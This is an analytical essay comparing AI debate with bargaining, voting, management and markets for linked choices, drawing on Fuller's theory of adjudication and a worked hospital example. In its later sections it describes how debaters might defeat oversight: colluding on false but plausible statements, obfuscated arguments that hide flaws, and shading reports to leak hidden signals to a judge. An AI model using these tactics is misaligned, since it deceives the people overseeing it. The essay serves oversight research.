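# Bargaining, voting, management and markets as alternatives to AI debate for interdependent choices

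## Fuller's forms of ordering and the design of AI debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who is less capable than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to oversee systems whose work they cannot assess directly. Debate resembles a trial, and legal theorists had long asked what kinds of question a trial can settle. One of them, the American legal philosopher Lon L. Fuller (1902–1978), who taught at Harvard, argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts do badly with a choice whose parts all depend on one another, such as setting every wage and price in an economy. He thought people should settle such a choice by agreement or leave it to a manager.

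If Fuller was right about courts, AI debate may share their weakness, especially on questions of value and strategy. Value questions are about what is worth wanting or how to weigh competing interests, and they have no agreed test of correctness. Strategy questions are about which course of action to take when the results will come late or can never be compared with what the alternatives would have produced. Questions of both kinds tend to be linked to one another, and bargaining, mediation, voting, managerial direction or markets could handle them instead of argument before a judge.

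### How Fuller tells the forms apart

Fuller worked on the problem for decades. He circulated *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* to a Harvard discussion group in 1957 and revised it in 1959 and 1961, but the *Harvard Law Review* published it only in December 1978, after his death. It is part of a larger project on what he called forms of social ordering, the standard ways people settle how they will act together. His longest list of these forms, which the contract scholar Atiyah reproduces in a review of Fuller's essays, has nine entries: custom, contract, property, officially declared law, adjudication, managerial direction, voting, mediation and the deliberate resort to chance, such as tossing a coin.

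Fuller distinguishes forms of ordering by how the affected person takes part in the decision. A party to a contract negotiates, a voter casts a ballot, and a party to an adjudication presents proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must consider them. Adjudication in this sense also happens outside courts. Warner's *Law and Social Order in Lon L. Fuller and F. A. Hayek* lists among Fuller's examples a father ruling on a quarrel between his children and a Senate trying a president.

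Fuller identified adjudication by its guarantee of a hearing. He rejected the more natural definition, that adjudication is whatever impartial judges do, because the judge of a livestock show is also impartial, and may even hold public office, but owes the owners of the cattle no hearing. Elections lack this guarantee too. A campaigner can offer voters excellent arguments, which may affect the result far more than the campaigner's own vote, but no institution promises that anyone will listen. Voters do nothing very wrong if they fall asleep in front of the television, whereas a judge who sleeps through counsel's argument fails to provide the hearing that was owed.

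Fuller therefore concluded that a decision that comes out of argument has to stand up to argument. A farmer with too many potatoes and hardly any onions might trade with a neighbour in the opposite position. Asked to defend the trade, the farmer will answer that it was good for both of them. Asked to defend it on general grounds, apart from what the two of them wanted, the farmer will not understand the question. Judges, however, are expected to defend their decisions on such grounds. Election results don't need that kind of defence either. Fuller argued that even if voters' preferences are emotional and beyond rational defence, a majority vote still gives social order a broad base of support, though he thought this view of democracy was impoverished and only partly true. A court lacks that kind of support. The losing side took part only by giving reasons, so if the ruling doesn't even claim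 to be based on reasons, the hearing was a farce.

A party who argues also needs a principle to argue from. "Give me that" may be a plea or a threat, but "Give me that, I have a right to it" appeals to a principle by which a third person could test the demand. Warner sets out Fuller's argument that disputes before an adjudicator tend to turn into claims of right or accusations of fault: participation means giving reasons, reasons need a principle to make them relevant, and a demand backed by a principle is a claim of right. The judge therefore needs a principle that governs the relation between the two parties, and some choices do not supply one.

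### Polycentric choices

Fuller called such choices polycentric, or many-centred, meaning that settling one part changes what is best for the others. His first example was a real bequest by a Mrs Timken, who died in 1959 according to the National Gallery of Art's provenance records. She left a miscellaneous collection of paintings to that gallery and the Metropolitan Museum "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which picture. Because the shares have to be equal, a concession on one painting calls for a concession on another. What each museum wants also depends on what else it receives. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows. In economic terms, its preferences are not separable. Ten paintings can be divided between two museums in 1,024 ways, and an argument for any one division has to address the whole division.

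Fuller thought a hearing on the matter would have no clear issue for either side to direct its proofs at. The judge would drift into mediating, or would fall back on the old method of letting one museum divide the collection and the other choose. One of the museums' lawyers told the probate judge that the museums were good friends and would work it out.

In another of Fuller's examples, a socialist state tells its courts to set all wages and prices. The courts would be too slow, but Fuller thought the interactions between prices were a bigger problem. A rise in the price of aluminium shifts the demand for thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic, and each of those shifts has effects of its own. A rise of three cents a pound affects one set of people and a rise of four cents may affect another, so the court cannot say who the parties are until it has decided on the increase. In a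 further example, a tribunal assigns the members of a football team to their positions. All eleven players could have their say, but moving Jones to quarterback affects the other ten differently from moving him to left end. Sheer numbers therefore do not make a choice polycentric, and neither does difficulty in establishing the facts, as Theil (2015) points out in *Polycentricity*.

Fuller compared this kind of problem to a spider web. Pulling one strand spreads tension through the whole web in a complicated pattern. Pulling twice as hard changes the pattern rather than simply doubling each tension, especially if a weak strand snaps. Warner quotes a companion image that is perhaps more useful, because it connects the web to the need for a principle. Nobody can build a bridge by laying down a separate principle for the angle between every pair of girders. Likewise, a judge cannot find a principle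 that governs Jones and the left end by themselves, because none exists.

Fuller insisted that the distinction is one of degree, because almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for failing to build an underpass at one crossing. If nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others on the line, the ruling in effect tells the railway to build underpasses everywhere, and blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than the underpasses would save. The parties to a suit about one accident cannot put that calculation before the court. Fuller thought courts could absorb much of this over time by using precedent flexibly. He saw the practical problem as knowing when the polycentric elements have come to dominate, but he gave no way to measure this.

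Fuller took the word "polycentric" from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. According to Swaminathan in *What the Centipede Knows*, Polanyi's meaning was unrelated to Fuller's. He used the word for a way of deciding in which many decision makers adjust to one another without a common blueprint.

Fuller wrote that he could see only two suitable methods for handling polycentric problems, managerial direction and contract, and he put "reciprocity" in brackets after "contract". This is a narrower proposal than later uses of his name might suggest. Under managerial direction, a superior assigns tasks or resources to serve a purpose the superior has set. Under contract, each side gives up something it values less for something it values more. These methods seem to match a distinction Warner finds throughout Fuller's work, between people who come together because they want the same thing (two farmers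 shifting a boulder from a shared road) and people who come together because they want different things (two farmers trading potatoes for onions). A coach can place the players on a football team because they all want to win, and the museums can trade because they want different pictures.

Markets fall under the second method because they consist of a great many contracts. Warner reports that Fuller would have left wages and prices to the free market for that reason. Theil adds that Fuller also included legislatures, because legislators negotiate and make deals too, but objects that linked problems trouble markets and legislatures no less than courts. Fuller did not list voting among the remedies. He discussed it at length as a form of ordering and explained why nobody demands reasons for a vote, but he did not say that voting can handle polycentric choices. He did not list mediation either,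 even though the judge in the Timken case would have moved towards it. Any case for replacing debate with voting or mediation therefore has to rest on grounds other than Fuller's authority.

### The debate game

In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters, normally copies of one AI system, see a question and each state an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides who won, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training adjusts both debaters towards whatever wins verdicts. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the training debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, having learned to choose that answer in the expectation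 of an attack.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows only one path through it. But if both debaters are strong and each picks the most damaging reply available, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot assess the moves of two Go professionals can still learn which of them is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

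The hope that a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system rests on one claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require. Replace the human judge with a quick program *H* that says yes or no. If the program can only check an answer put in front of it, it can settle the problems in a class called NP. Let two players of unlimited ability argue before it, and the answer to a question *q* becomes the truth of a formula with alternating quantifiers:

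∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the debate ends with *H* returning yes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the same quick program can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class is believed to be far larger, and it contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs.

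Counting primes shows how debate can let a weak judge settle a large question. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which together imply a figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob again says which part is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

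This works because the total is the sum of its parts, which is not true of Fuller's web, where doubling the pull does not double the tensions. *AI safety via debate* concedes a similar problem, since many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence together and a debate follows only one. One debater could summarise the whole and the other could attack any piece of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine by something like addition, but may not work otherwise.

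Debate can still handle linked choices in principle. Go is highly polycentric, since each stone changes the value of the others, yet it falls within PSPACE when the number of turns is limited. But Go ends in a score that a novice can count. The division of the Timken paintings has no such score, and neither does the choice of holiday, unless the judge can rank destinations two at a time. The paper would have the judge reward a debater who argues that Alaska and Bali are too unlike to compare, if that claim survives attack. That answer is honest, but it doesn't settle where the traveller should go.

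The early evidence comes from a task that does have a right answer. Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in prose, so the researchers used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit, one assigned to tell the truth and the other to lie, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the truthful side won 88.9% of the time, and with four pixels accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand. When the liar could instead win on any wrong guess by the judge, the truthful side's average fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The result shows that evidence selected by opponents can inform a judge much better than random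 evidence does. It has little bearing on questions without a label to check, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the central claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

The original argument for debate also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that the system involved no randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that cover systems that behave randomly and in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. These protocols make honest debate computationally feasible, but they don't give the judge a way to score a division of paintings.

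### What debate shares with a court, and what could take its place

Irving and colleagues cite legal argument as a useful analogy for AI debate, since experts in court regularly explain technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing of the field. In both settings, opponents present reasons and evidence to someone impartial, who decides between them. Unlike opponents in court, AI debaters are not assigned sides, so both may defend the same answer. They also need only expose a flaw in one of an opponent's points, whereas a human debating contest would penalise a speaker for leaving the others unanswered.

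A third difference, which matters more for Fuller's argument, is that AI debaters are not the people whom the decision affects. In Fuller's account, the affected people argue their own case, and adjudication breaks down when their arguments can no longer bear on the outcome. AI debaters have nothing at stake except the verdict, and the players and the aluminium buyers take no part in the debate. The part of Fuller's case that concerns fairness to the parties therefore does not apply directly, because AI debate was never meant to give those people a hearing. The rest of his case does apply, since a debate about the paintings would still lack a clear issue, and its judge would need a principle for preferring one complete division to another.

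Telling the debaters to find terms that suit them both would not turn them into negotiators either. A negotiation needs outcomes in which both sides gain, and the debate game deliberately excludes these so that rivalry keeps the debaters from colluding. *AI safety via debate* considers rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warns that they could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

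For another procedure to replace debate, it would have to settle the question without a judge's verdict on arguments. It would also have to keep a stronger system answerable to weaker people, which is what debate was invented to do. Suppose each museum, as principal, sends an AI agent to bargain on its behalf. If the agents reach terms that both principals accept, the division is settled and nobody has to show that it was the correct one. But the Gallery may have accepted a poor share because its own agent misjudged or misdescribed the Bellows, and the agreement would not reveal this. Bargaining can replace debate as a means of oversight, as well as a means of decision, only if somebody at the Gallery can assess the terms or some other check exists.

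A procedure would complement debate by handling the linked choice and leaving to debate the questions within it that proof can settle. For example, the agents bargain over who gets which paintings, while two debaters argue before a curator about whether the Cézanne is genuine. Human institutions already combine the forms in this way. Atiyah notes Fuller's view that modern arbitration is a simple kind of adjudication founded on contract, and labour arbitrators hear grievances under terms that employer and union have negotiated. The two tasks will not always be separable. If the curator finds that the Cézanne is a forgery, the value of every other painting changes for the museum that was going to get the Cézanne, and the agents would have to reopen the whole bargain.

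## A worked example of two linked decisions settled in several ways

The procedures can be compared on an invented case that is small enough to work out in full. A hospital has to decide whether to open an intensive-care ward (A) and whether to open a clinic (B). It can afford either one, but opening both would force it to cut existing services. Three equally large groups care about the result. Group 1 is surgical patients, who mostly want the ward. Group 2 is people with long-term illnesses, who mostly want the clinic. Both groups depend on the existing services. Group 3 lives in a new suburb and uses none of those services, so the cuts would not harm it.

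Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers. Each pair is a package, meaning a complete set of answers to the linked questions. The table gives the value, in points, that each group places on each package.

| Package | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| B only | 6 | 10 | 3 | 19 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

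The example assumes that everyone knows these values, that each group reports its own honestly, and that a point is worth the same to every group. Real choices rarely meet all three conditions, though some of the procedures don't require the third.

### Separable preferences

People have separable preferences if the answer they want on one question does not depend on the answers to the others. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge, 2018) tests for this by fixing the result on one question each way in turn and checking whether the preferred answer to the other changes. Group 1 wants the ward if the clinic stays closed (10 against 4) but would rather not have it if the clinic opens (6 against 0), so its preferences are not separable. Group 2's answers change in the same way.

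Group 3, however, has separable preferences. It wants the ward whether the clinic stays closed (5 against 0) or opens (10 against 3), and it wants the clinic whatever happens to the ward. Its values do not add up, since the ward alone is worth 5 and the clinic alone 3 but the two together are worth 10. This doesn't affect separability, which depends only on which answer a group prefers and not on how strongly.

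A shared budget is enough to link two projects that otherwise have little to do with each other. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) modelled voters who care about the total cost of what passes and found that these voters' preferences were nonseparable in all but the most extreme cases.

### Voting on the questions and voting on packages

Suppose the hospital holds one vote on A and another on B, and each group votes for the answers in its favourite package. Group 1 votes for the ward and against the clinic, group 2 does the opposite, and group 3 votes for both. Each proposal passes by two to one, so the hospital opens both, even though groups 1 and 2 rank that package last. In a direct contest, any other package would beat it by two to one, even doing nothing.

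The ballot causes this result because group 1 cannot write "yes to the ward, unless the clinic opens" on it. Bjorkman and colleagues cite an example with an even worse outcome than the hospital's, by the political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou, in which the winning combination is every voter's last choice.

Holding the votes one after the other helps. If the ward comes first, it passes as before. Groups 1 and 2 then vote against the clinic because they know the ward will open, and the hospital ends up with A only. If the clinic comes first, the same reasoning produces B only, so whoever sets the order decides the result. If the groups look ahead, however, the order stops mattering. They can see that whichever project passes first will shut out the other, so they treat the first vote as a choice between A only and B only. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A only, so it wins in either order. When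 the clinic comes first, group 3 has to vote against it, although it would always like a clinic, because passing it would rule out the ward. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that sequential voting prevents the choice of a package that loses to every other. The separate votes chose such a package.

The hospital could also put the packages themselves to a vote. If each group names only its favourite, three packages get one vote each. If the groups rank all four, "A only" beats each of the others head to head. It beats "neither" unanimously, and "both" and "B only" by two to one. Group 3 decides the contest with "B only", because it gives "A only" 5 points and "B only" 3. Head-to-head votes use only each group's ranking, so nobody has to compare one group's points with another's.

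### Bargaining

The groups could negotiate instead. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed that two rational bargainers should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains, with each side's gain measured from what it would get without an agreement. He derived this rule from a few conditions. No other option may be better for both sides. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change the choice. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. The units in which either side measures its satisfaction must not affect the choice.

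Nash's paper deals with two people, but the product extends naturally to three. If *u* is a group's value for a package and *d* is its value for no agreement, the rule is to maximise

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃)

Suppose that without an agreement the hospital opens neither. "A only" gives the groups gains of 6, 2 and 5, with a product of 60. "B only" gives gains of 2, 6 and 3, with a product of 36. The rule leaves out any option that makes a bargainer worse off than no agreement. This excludes "Both", because groups 1 and 2 would each lose 4 points. Its product is 160 only because those two losses multiply to a positive number. The groups therefore settle on "A only".

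Nash also allowed bargainers to agree on a lottery. The rule would then choose "A only" with a probability of about 5/7 and "B only" with a probability of about 2/7, raising the product of the expected gains to about 67.6. The example excludes lotteries because a hospital is unlikely to draw lots for its intensive-care ward.

The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If the board had already approved the clinic, group 2 would lose 4 points by moving from B only to A only, so it would refuse. Groups 1 and 3 would together gain 6 points from the move, so they might buy group 2's consent if points could be turned into money. Otherwise the hospital would open the clinic.

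Bargaining works even if the two groups' points are not comparable. If group 2 measured its satisfaction in units half as large, all its values would double and so would every product, to 120 and 72, and "A only" would still be ahead. But Nash's theory does assume that the bargainers fully know each other's preferences and are equally skilled. In his example, two people barter nine objects, and for simplicity he values a bundle at the sum of the values of the things in it. The Timken paintings would break that assumption, but the bargaining rule does not rely on it, because the rule uses only the value each side gets from the complete bargain.

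### A manager's total and a payment rule

A manager who wants the greatest total benefit adds up the points and picks A only, by 21 to 19. Another manager might think that people with long-term illnesses have the most pressing needs and count group 2 double. A only then scores 10 + 12 + 5 = 27 and B only scores 6 + 20 + 3 = 29, so this manager opens the clinic. B only beats A only whenever group 2 gets more than one and a half times the weight of the other groups. Both managers have the same information and add correctly, but the weights are part of each manager's purpose and can't be worked out from the table.

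The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule also looks for the highest total, but it relies on payments rather than on a manager who already knows the values. It takes its name from three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, and it belongs to mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Each group states what every package is worth to it in money. The rule selects the package with the highest total and charges each group the loss that its participation causes the others. If *a* is the selected package, Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, gives the payment of group *i* as

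(the highest total the other groups could have had without *i*) − (the total the other groups get from *a*)

Suppose each point is worth a million dollars. The rule selects A only, with a total of 21. Without group 1, the other two groups would have chosen B only, which is worth 13 to them, over A only, which is worth 11. Group 1 therefore pays the difference of 2. That leaves it with 8, more than the 6 it would have had from B only. Without group 2, the others would have chosen A only anyway, so group 2 pays nothing. Without group 3, A only and B only would have tied at 16. Breaking the tie costs the others nothing, so group 3 pays nothing either.

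The payments are meant to make honest reporting the best policy for each group acting alone, so the hospital cannot simply return group 1's 2 million to the three groups. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explain that the money has to be wasted or given to people who had no vote, because voters who expected a share would have a reason to distort their reports. They add that dividing the money equally would do little harm with more than a hundred or so voters, but the hospital has only three voting groups.

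Totals also settle cases in which head-to-head votes produce no overall winner. In Tideman and Tullock's example with three voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The options' total values are 90, 80 and 70 dollars respectively, so the rule selects A.

However, measuring preferences by willingness to pay gives richer groups more weight. Suppose group 2 were richer and would pay twice as much for everything. The rule would then select B only, by 29 to 27, and charge group 2 the 6 million that the other groups lose. This is the same reversal that the second manager produced, but here it results from group 2's wealth, not from anyone's judgment that its needs are greater.

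### Debating the same choice

Separate debates on A and on B can go wrong much as the separate votes did. Suppose each judge wants the highest total. In the debate about the ward, one debater argues that opening it would raise the total from 8 to 21 and make every group better off. In the debate about the clinic, one debater argues that opening it would raise the total from 8 to 19 and also benefit every group. Neither debater is lying, because each argument is true if the other facility stays closed. But if both debaters win, the hospital opens both facilities and the total is 10.

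The opponents can reply, just as truthfully, that if the clinic opens, adding the ward will cut the total from 19 to 10, and if the ward opens, adding the clinic will cut it from 21 to 10. If the opponents win both debates, the hospital opens neither. The total is then 8, and all three groups are worse off than they would have been with either project alone. Each judge needs to know the other's verdict before reaching one. Fuller expected the same problem, on a larger scale, in a hearing on the Timken paintings. The debaters can avoid it by arguing about the ward and the clinic together, but they are then debating packages instead of separate decisions.

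*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) describes a format that would suit such a debate. Each AI debater commits to an answer after seeing the earlier ones, the debaters present evidence over several rounds, and the human judge then chooses among the proposed answers. In the hospital's case, one debater could propose A only and another B only. The judge would have six values to compare, and could easily check the two remaining packages in case both debaters had missed something better. A judge who wants the highest total should pick A only. The debate would not settle whether to count group 2 double, though, and given the same evidence, a judge who did so would be right to pick B only.

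With 20 linked yes-or-no questions there are 2²⁰ packages, or 1,048,576. A judge who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need almost 2,185 working days. In a debate the judge doesn't have to check them all. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) says the method is attractive because the judge only adjudicates between competing solutions, so the opponent has the job of finding a better package. This works only if the opponent can find one and the judge can compare two packages of 20 answers each, in which any answer may change the value of the rest.

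Letting the opponent challenge one answer at a time would be easier, but it can fail even in the hospital example. Suppose a debater proposes B only, the clinic without the ward, which is worth 19. Removing the clinic lowers the total to 8, and adding the ward lowers it to 10, so both challenges fail. A only, the ward without the clinic, is worth 21, but reaching it requires changing both answers at once. With 20 questions, an opponent can change one answer in 20 ways, two in 190 ways and three in 1,140 ways. If the better package differs in ten answers, it is one of 184,756 candidates.

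## Keeping debate by splitting the choice or arguing over whole packages

These numbers count against debate only if some other procedure handles linked questions better, and some of Fuller's critics doubt that any does. Debaters can also address linked questions by splitting them until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle, or by defending complete packages for the judge to compare.

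### Courts that already decide linked questions

Fuller concedes part of the case for courts in his remark about the flexible use of precedent. For example, a court that has ordered an underpass at one busy crossing can rule in the next case that a quiet crossing is different.

Theil goes further and argues that because common-law courts follow earlier decisions, almost every ruling affects people who had no chance to influence the case. Yet critics raise polycentricity against environmental and human rights claims and not against tax or private law, where the same links exist. Private bargains have them too. When a carmaker and its dealers agree on the price of a model, the price changes demand, which changes the wages, production costs and advertising budgets that the price was based on. Theil thinks decision makers of every kind cause unintended effects, guess at facts and force new problems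 into familiar patterns.

His best example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in state schools. The ruling reached far beyond the children named in the case. Fuller would have sent a polycentric problem to markets or legislatures, but both had already failed those children. People with little power bargain badly, and many segregated states kept Black citizens from registering to vote.

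But the Court in *Brown* had a principle to apply. The linked choices came afterwards, when somebody had to decide which pupils would go to which schools. Chayes (1976), in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, described how American federal judges handled that kind of work. Typically, the judge asked the two sides to agree on an order, or asked one side for a draft. Both had reason to compromise, because the judge would settle whatever they left open and might settle it badly for them. In Louisville, the judge wrote the desegregation order in conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer, without formal hearings. In Boston, outside experts appointed by the court drafted the order. The judge continued to supervise the order and could change it. Chayes concluded that the trial judge had become a "policy planner and manager".

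Chayes admitted that his evidence was impressionistic and the record uneven. Court-ordered redrawing of electoral districts had worked reasonably well, school desegregation had produced mixed results at best, and some attempts to run state institutions looked like failures. He also granted that a court has little basis for weighing one claim on public money against another. He reports Fuller's own objection that such work is parasitic, because it depends on the moral authority courts earn from ordinary adjudication and too much of it would use that authority up.

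Chayes gives good evidence that a court can handle a linked choice, but much weaker evidence that argument before a judge can. The judges he describes handled the linked part by presiding over negotiations and by managing, which are close to the two methods Fuller recommended. The judge in an AI debate, by contrast, only picks a winner. Courts also use precedent to correct mistakes over a run of similar cases, but that is hard to transfer to AI debate because a strategy question may come up only once.

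### Splitting a question until a judge can settle it

Debate can use recursion, a tool that courts mostly lack. Debaters split a claim repeatedly, so a judge can test a count of primes by checking a single number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies recursion to a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change. Another challenges a function, then a single step in it, and finally whether the live system runs the version of a shared library that the first AI relied on. A human can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

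This works if the honest debater can tell where the flaw is. Otherwise, debate runs into what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong. But she divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to say which interval does, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number. Bob therefore loses, although both debaters know Alice's argument has a flaw somewhere.

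In the prover–estimator protocol, which first appeared in 2025, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

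If one of Alice's *q* subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/*q* probability of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so she can show an error of only 1/*q*. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/*q*², so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The drawback is that Bob can also spread small doubts over the parts of a sound argument. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument can survive small doubts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, however the errors are related to one another. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

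probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means a robust argument. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The conclusion could therefore be certain to fail even if each favourable study had only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all *n* subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, and that error could be in any of the *n* subclaims, so ρ is *n*. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrected.

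*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. If ρ for that step is above an agreed limit, she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's main claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of landing on another false one. With ρ at 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and about 300 debates have a 99% chance. If each step has 99 subclaims, a complete check would cover 970,299 claims.

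The newer protocol gives a guarantee for each question, while the prover–estimator protocol gives one only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same decomposition if it can only put questions to the human judge and uses no information about how the judge reaches the answers. An argument with a high ρ therefore takes a lot of work to check under any protocol of this kind.

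### Whether a linked choice is stable

Neither paper applies the condition to choices with many linked parts. Doing so is an extrapolation, but it needs little arithmetic.

Suppose Alice claims that one division of the ten Timken paintings is the best. She could offer ten subclaims, one for each painting, that it is with the right museum given where the others are going. All ten have to be true, so ρ is 10. Splitting the claim this way is also unsound, because all ten subclaims can be true even when moving two paintings at once would give a better division. Single changes failed in the hospital example for the same reason.

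To make the split sound, Alice could offer, for each of the other 1,023 divisions, a subclaim that it is no better than hers. All of these must be true as well, and ρ rises to 1,023. She could instead split the rival divisions into two halves, then split each half, and so on. Each step would have a ρ of only 2, but the product over ten steps is 1,024. This is the prime-number problem again, with a better division in place of a factor. If Bob knows of a better division, he can name it and win an ordinary debate. If neither debater can find one, the newer protocols will tend to reject Alice's claim even when it is true.

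The links don't cause this, because the definition of stability allows errors to occur together. If the Cézanne has a 1% chance of being a forgery, and a forgery would falsify all ten subclaims at once, the risk to the conclusion is still 1%. But if there are ten separate possible errors, each with a 1% chance, and any one of them would overturn the conclusion, the risk can reach 10%. A linked choice might therefore pass the test if its conclusion can survive some errors. The claim that one division is clearly better than one particular rival on most of a long list of considerations could be as stable as the claim about the drug. The claim that it is better than every rival usually won't be, unless somebody finds an argument that rules out many rivals at once.

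Failing the test does not make debate dangerous, because an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim without stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to ensure that a true claim wins. A protocol that sometimes gives no answer may be good enough for a research question, but the museums need an answer because they have to divide the paintings.

### Defending a whole package

Slack is easier to find when the judge compares one complete package with another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend something similar for open-ended tasks, although they were not writing about linked choices. One debater proposes and defends a whole solution, and the other looks for flaws. The researchers would train the critic several times for every change to the proposer, so that the proposer always faces a critic that has learned to attack its current methods. Human arbitrators also judge whole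 packages when the rules require them to choose one side's final offer unchanged.

This arrangement avoids much of Fuller's difficulty, because the judge doesn't need a separate principle for the Renoir and the debaters have a clear issue to argue about. It can suit work whose parts all depend on one another, as large programs show. But a program either does its job or fails a test, while every division of the paintings leaves some museum without a picture it wanted. A critic can always point to that loss, and the judge must then decide how much it matters.

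Researchers who favour debate have been cautious about questions of that kind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had made an AI system safe to use. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The system they consider does AI research inside a company, on tasks such as choosing a rule for storing context in a software tool, and they exclude questions that involve value judgments. They chose this narrow domain partly because they expect human judges to have less systematic bias there. Judges' random errors should cancel out during training, but a shared bias would not.

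The exclusion limits what Buhl and colleagues claim for debate, but it is not evidence that debate fails on values. Two other features of their sketch matter as much for linked choices. They need their questions to be stable, but they left blank the space for evidence of this. They also assume a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage and retraining can correct the system. A one-off, high-stakes strategy question does not fit that assumption.

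Their worry about judges has some mathematical support. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who must learn what the judge accepts from verdicts alone. For any number *d* above 1, they constructed cases in which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is reliable, but at least a fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. A learner who sees the correct answers does much better, even if a few of them are corrupted. These are worst cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn at all but cooperating ones can, with the second debater raising objections in good faith. However, cooperation would remove the rivalry that is supposed to prevent collusion.

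Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may have used the debate to signal something irrelevant to it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the paper's mathematical model, Alice reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and Bob can challenge any report. The judge has to tolerate small errors because both debaters estimate from samples, so Alice can shade every report slightly up or down to signal an irrelevant fact. Below a certain limit, the shading hardly affects her chance of winning, but the information in the record builds up over the rounds.

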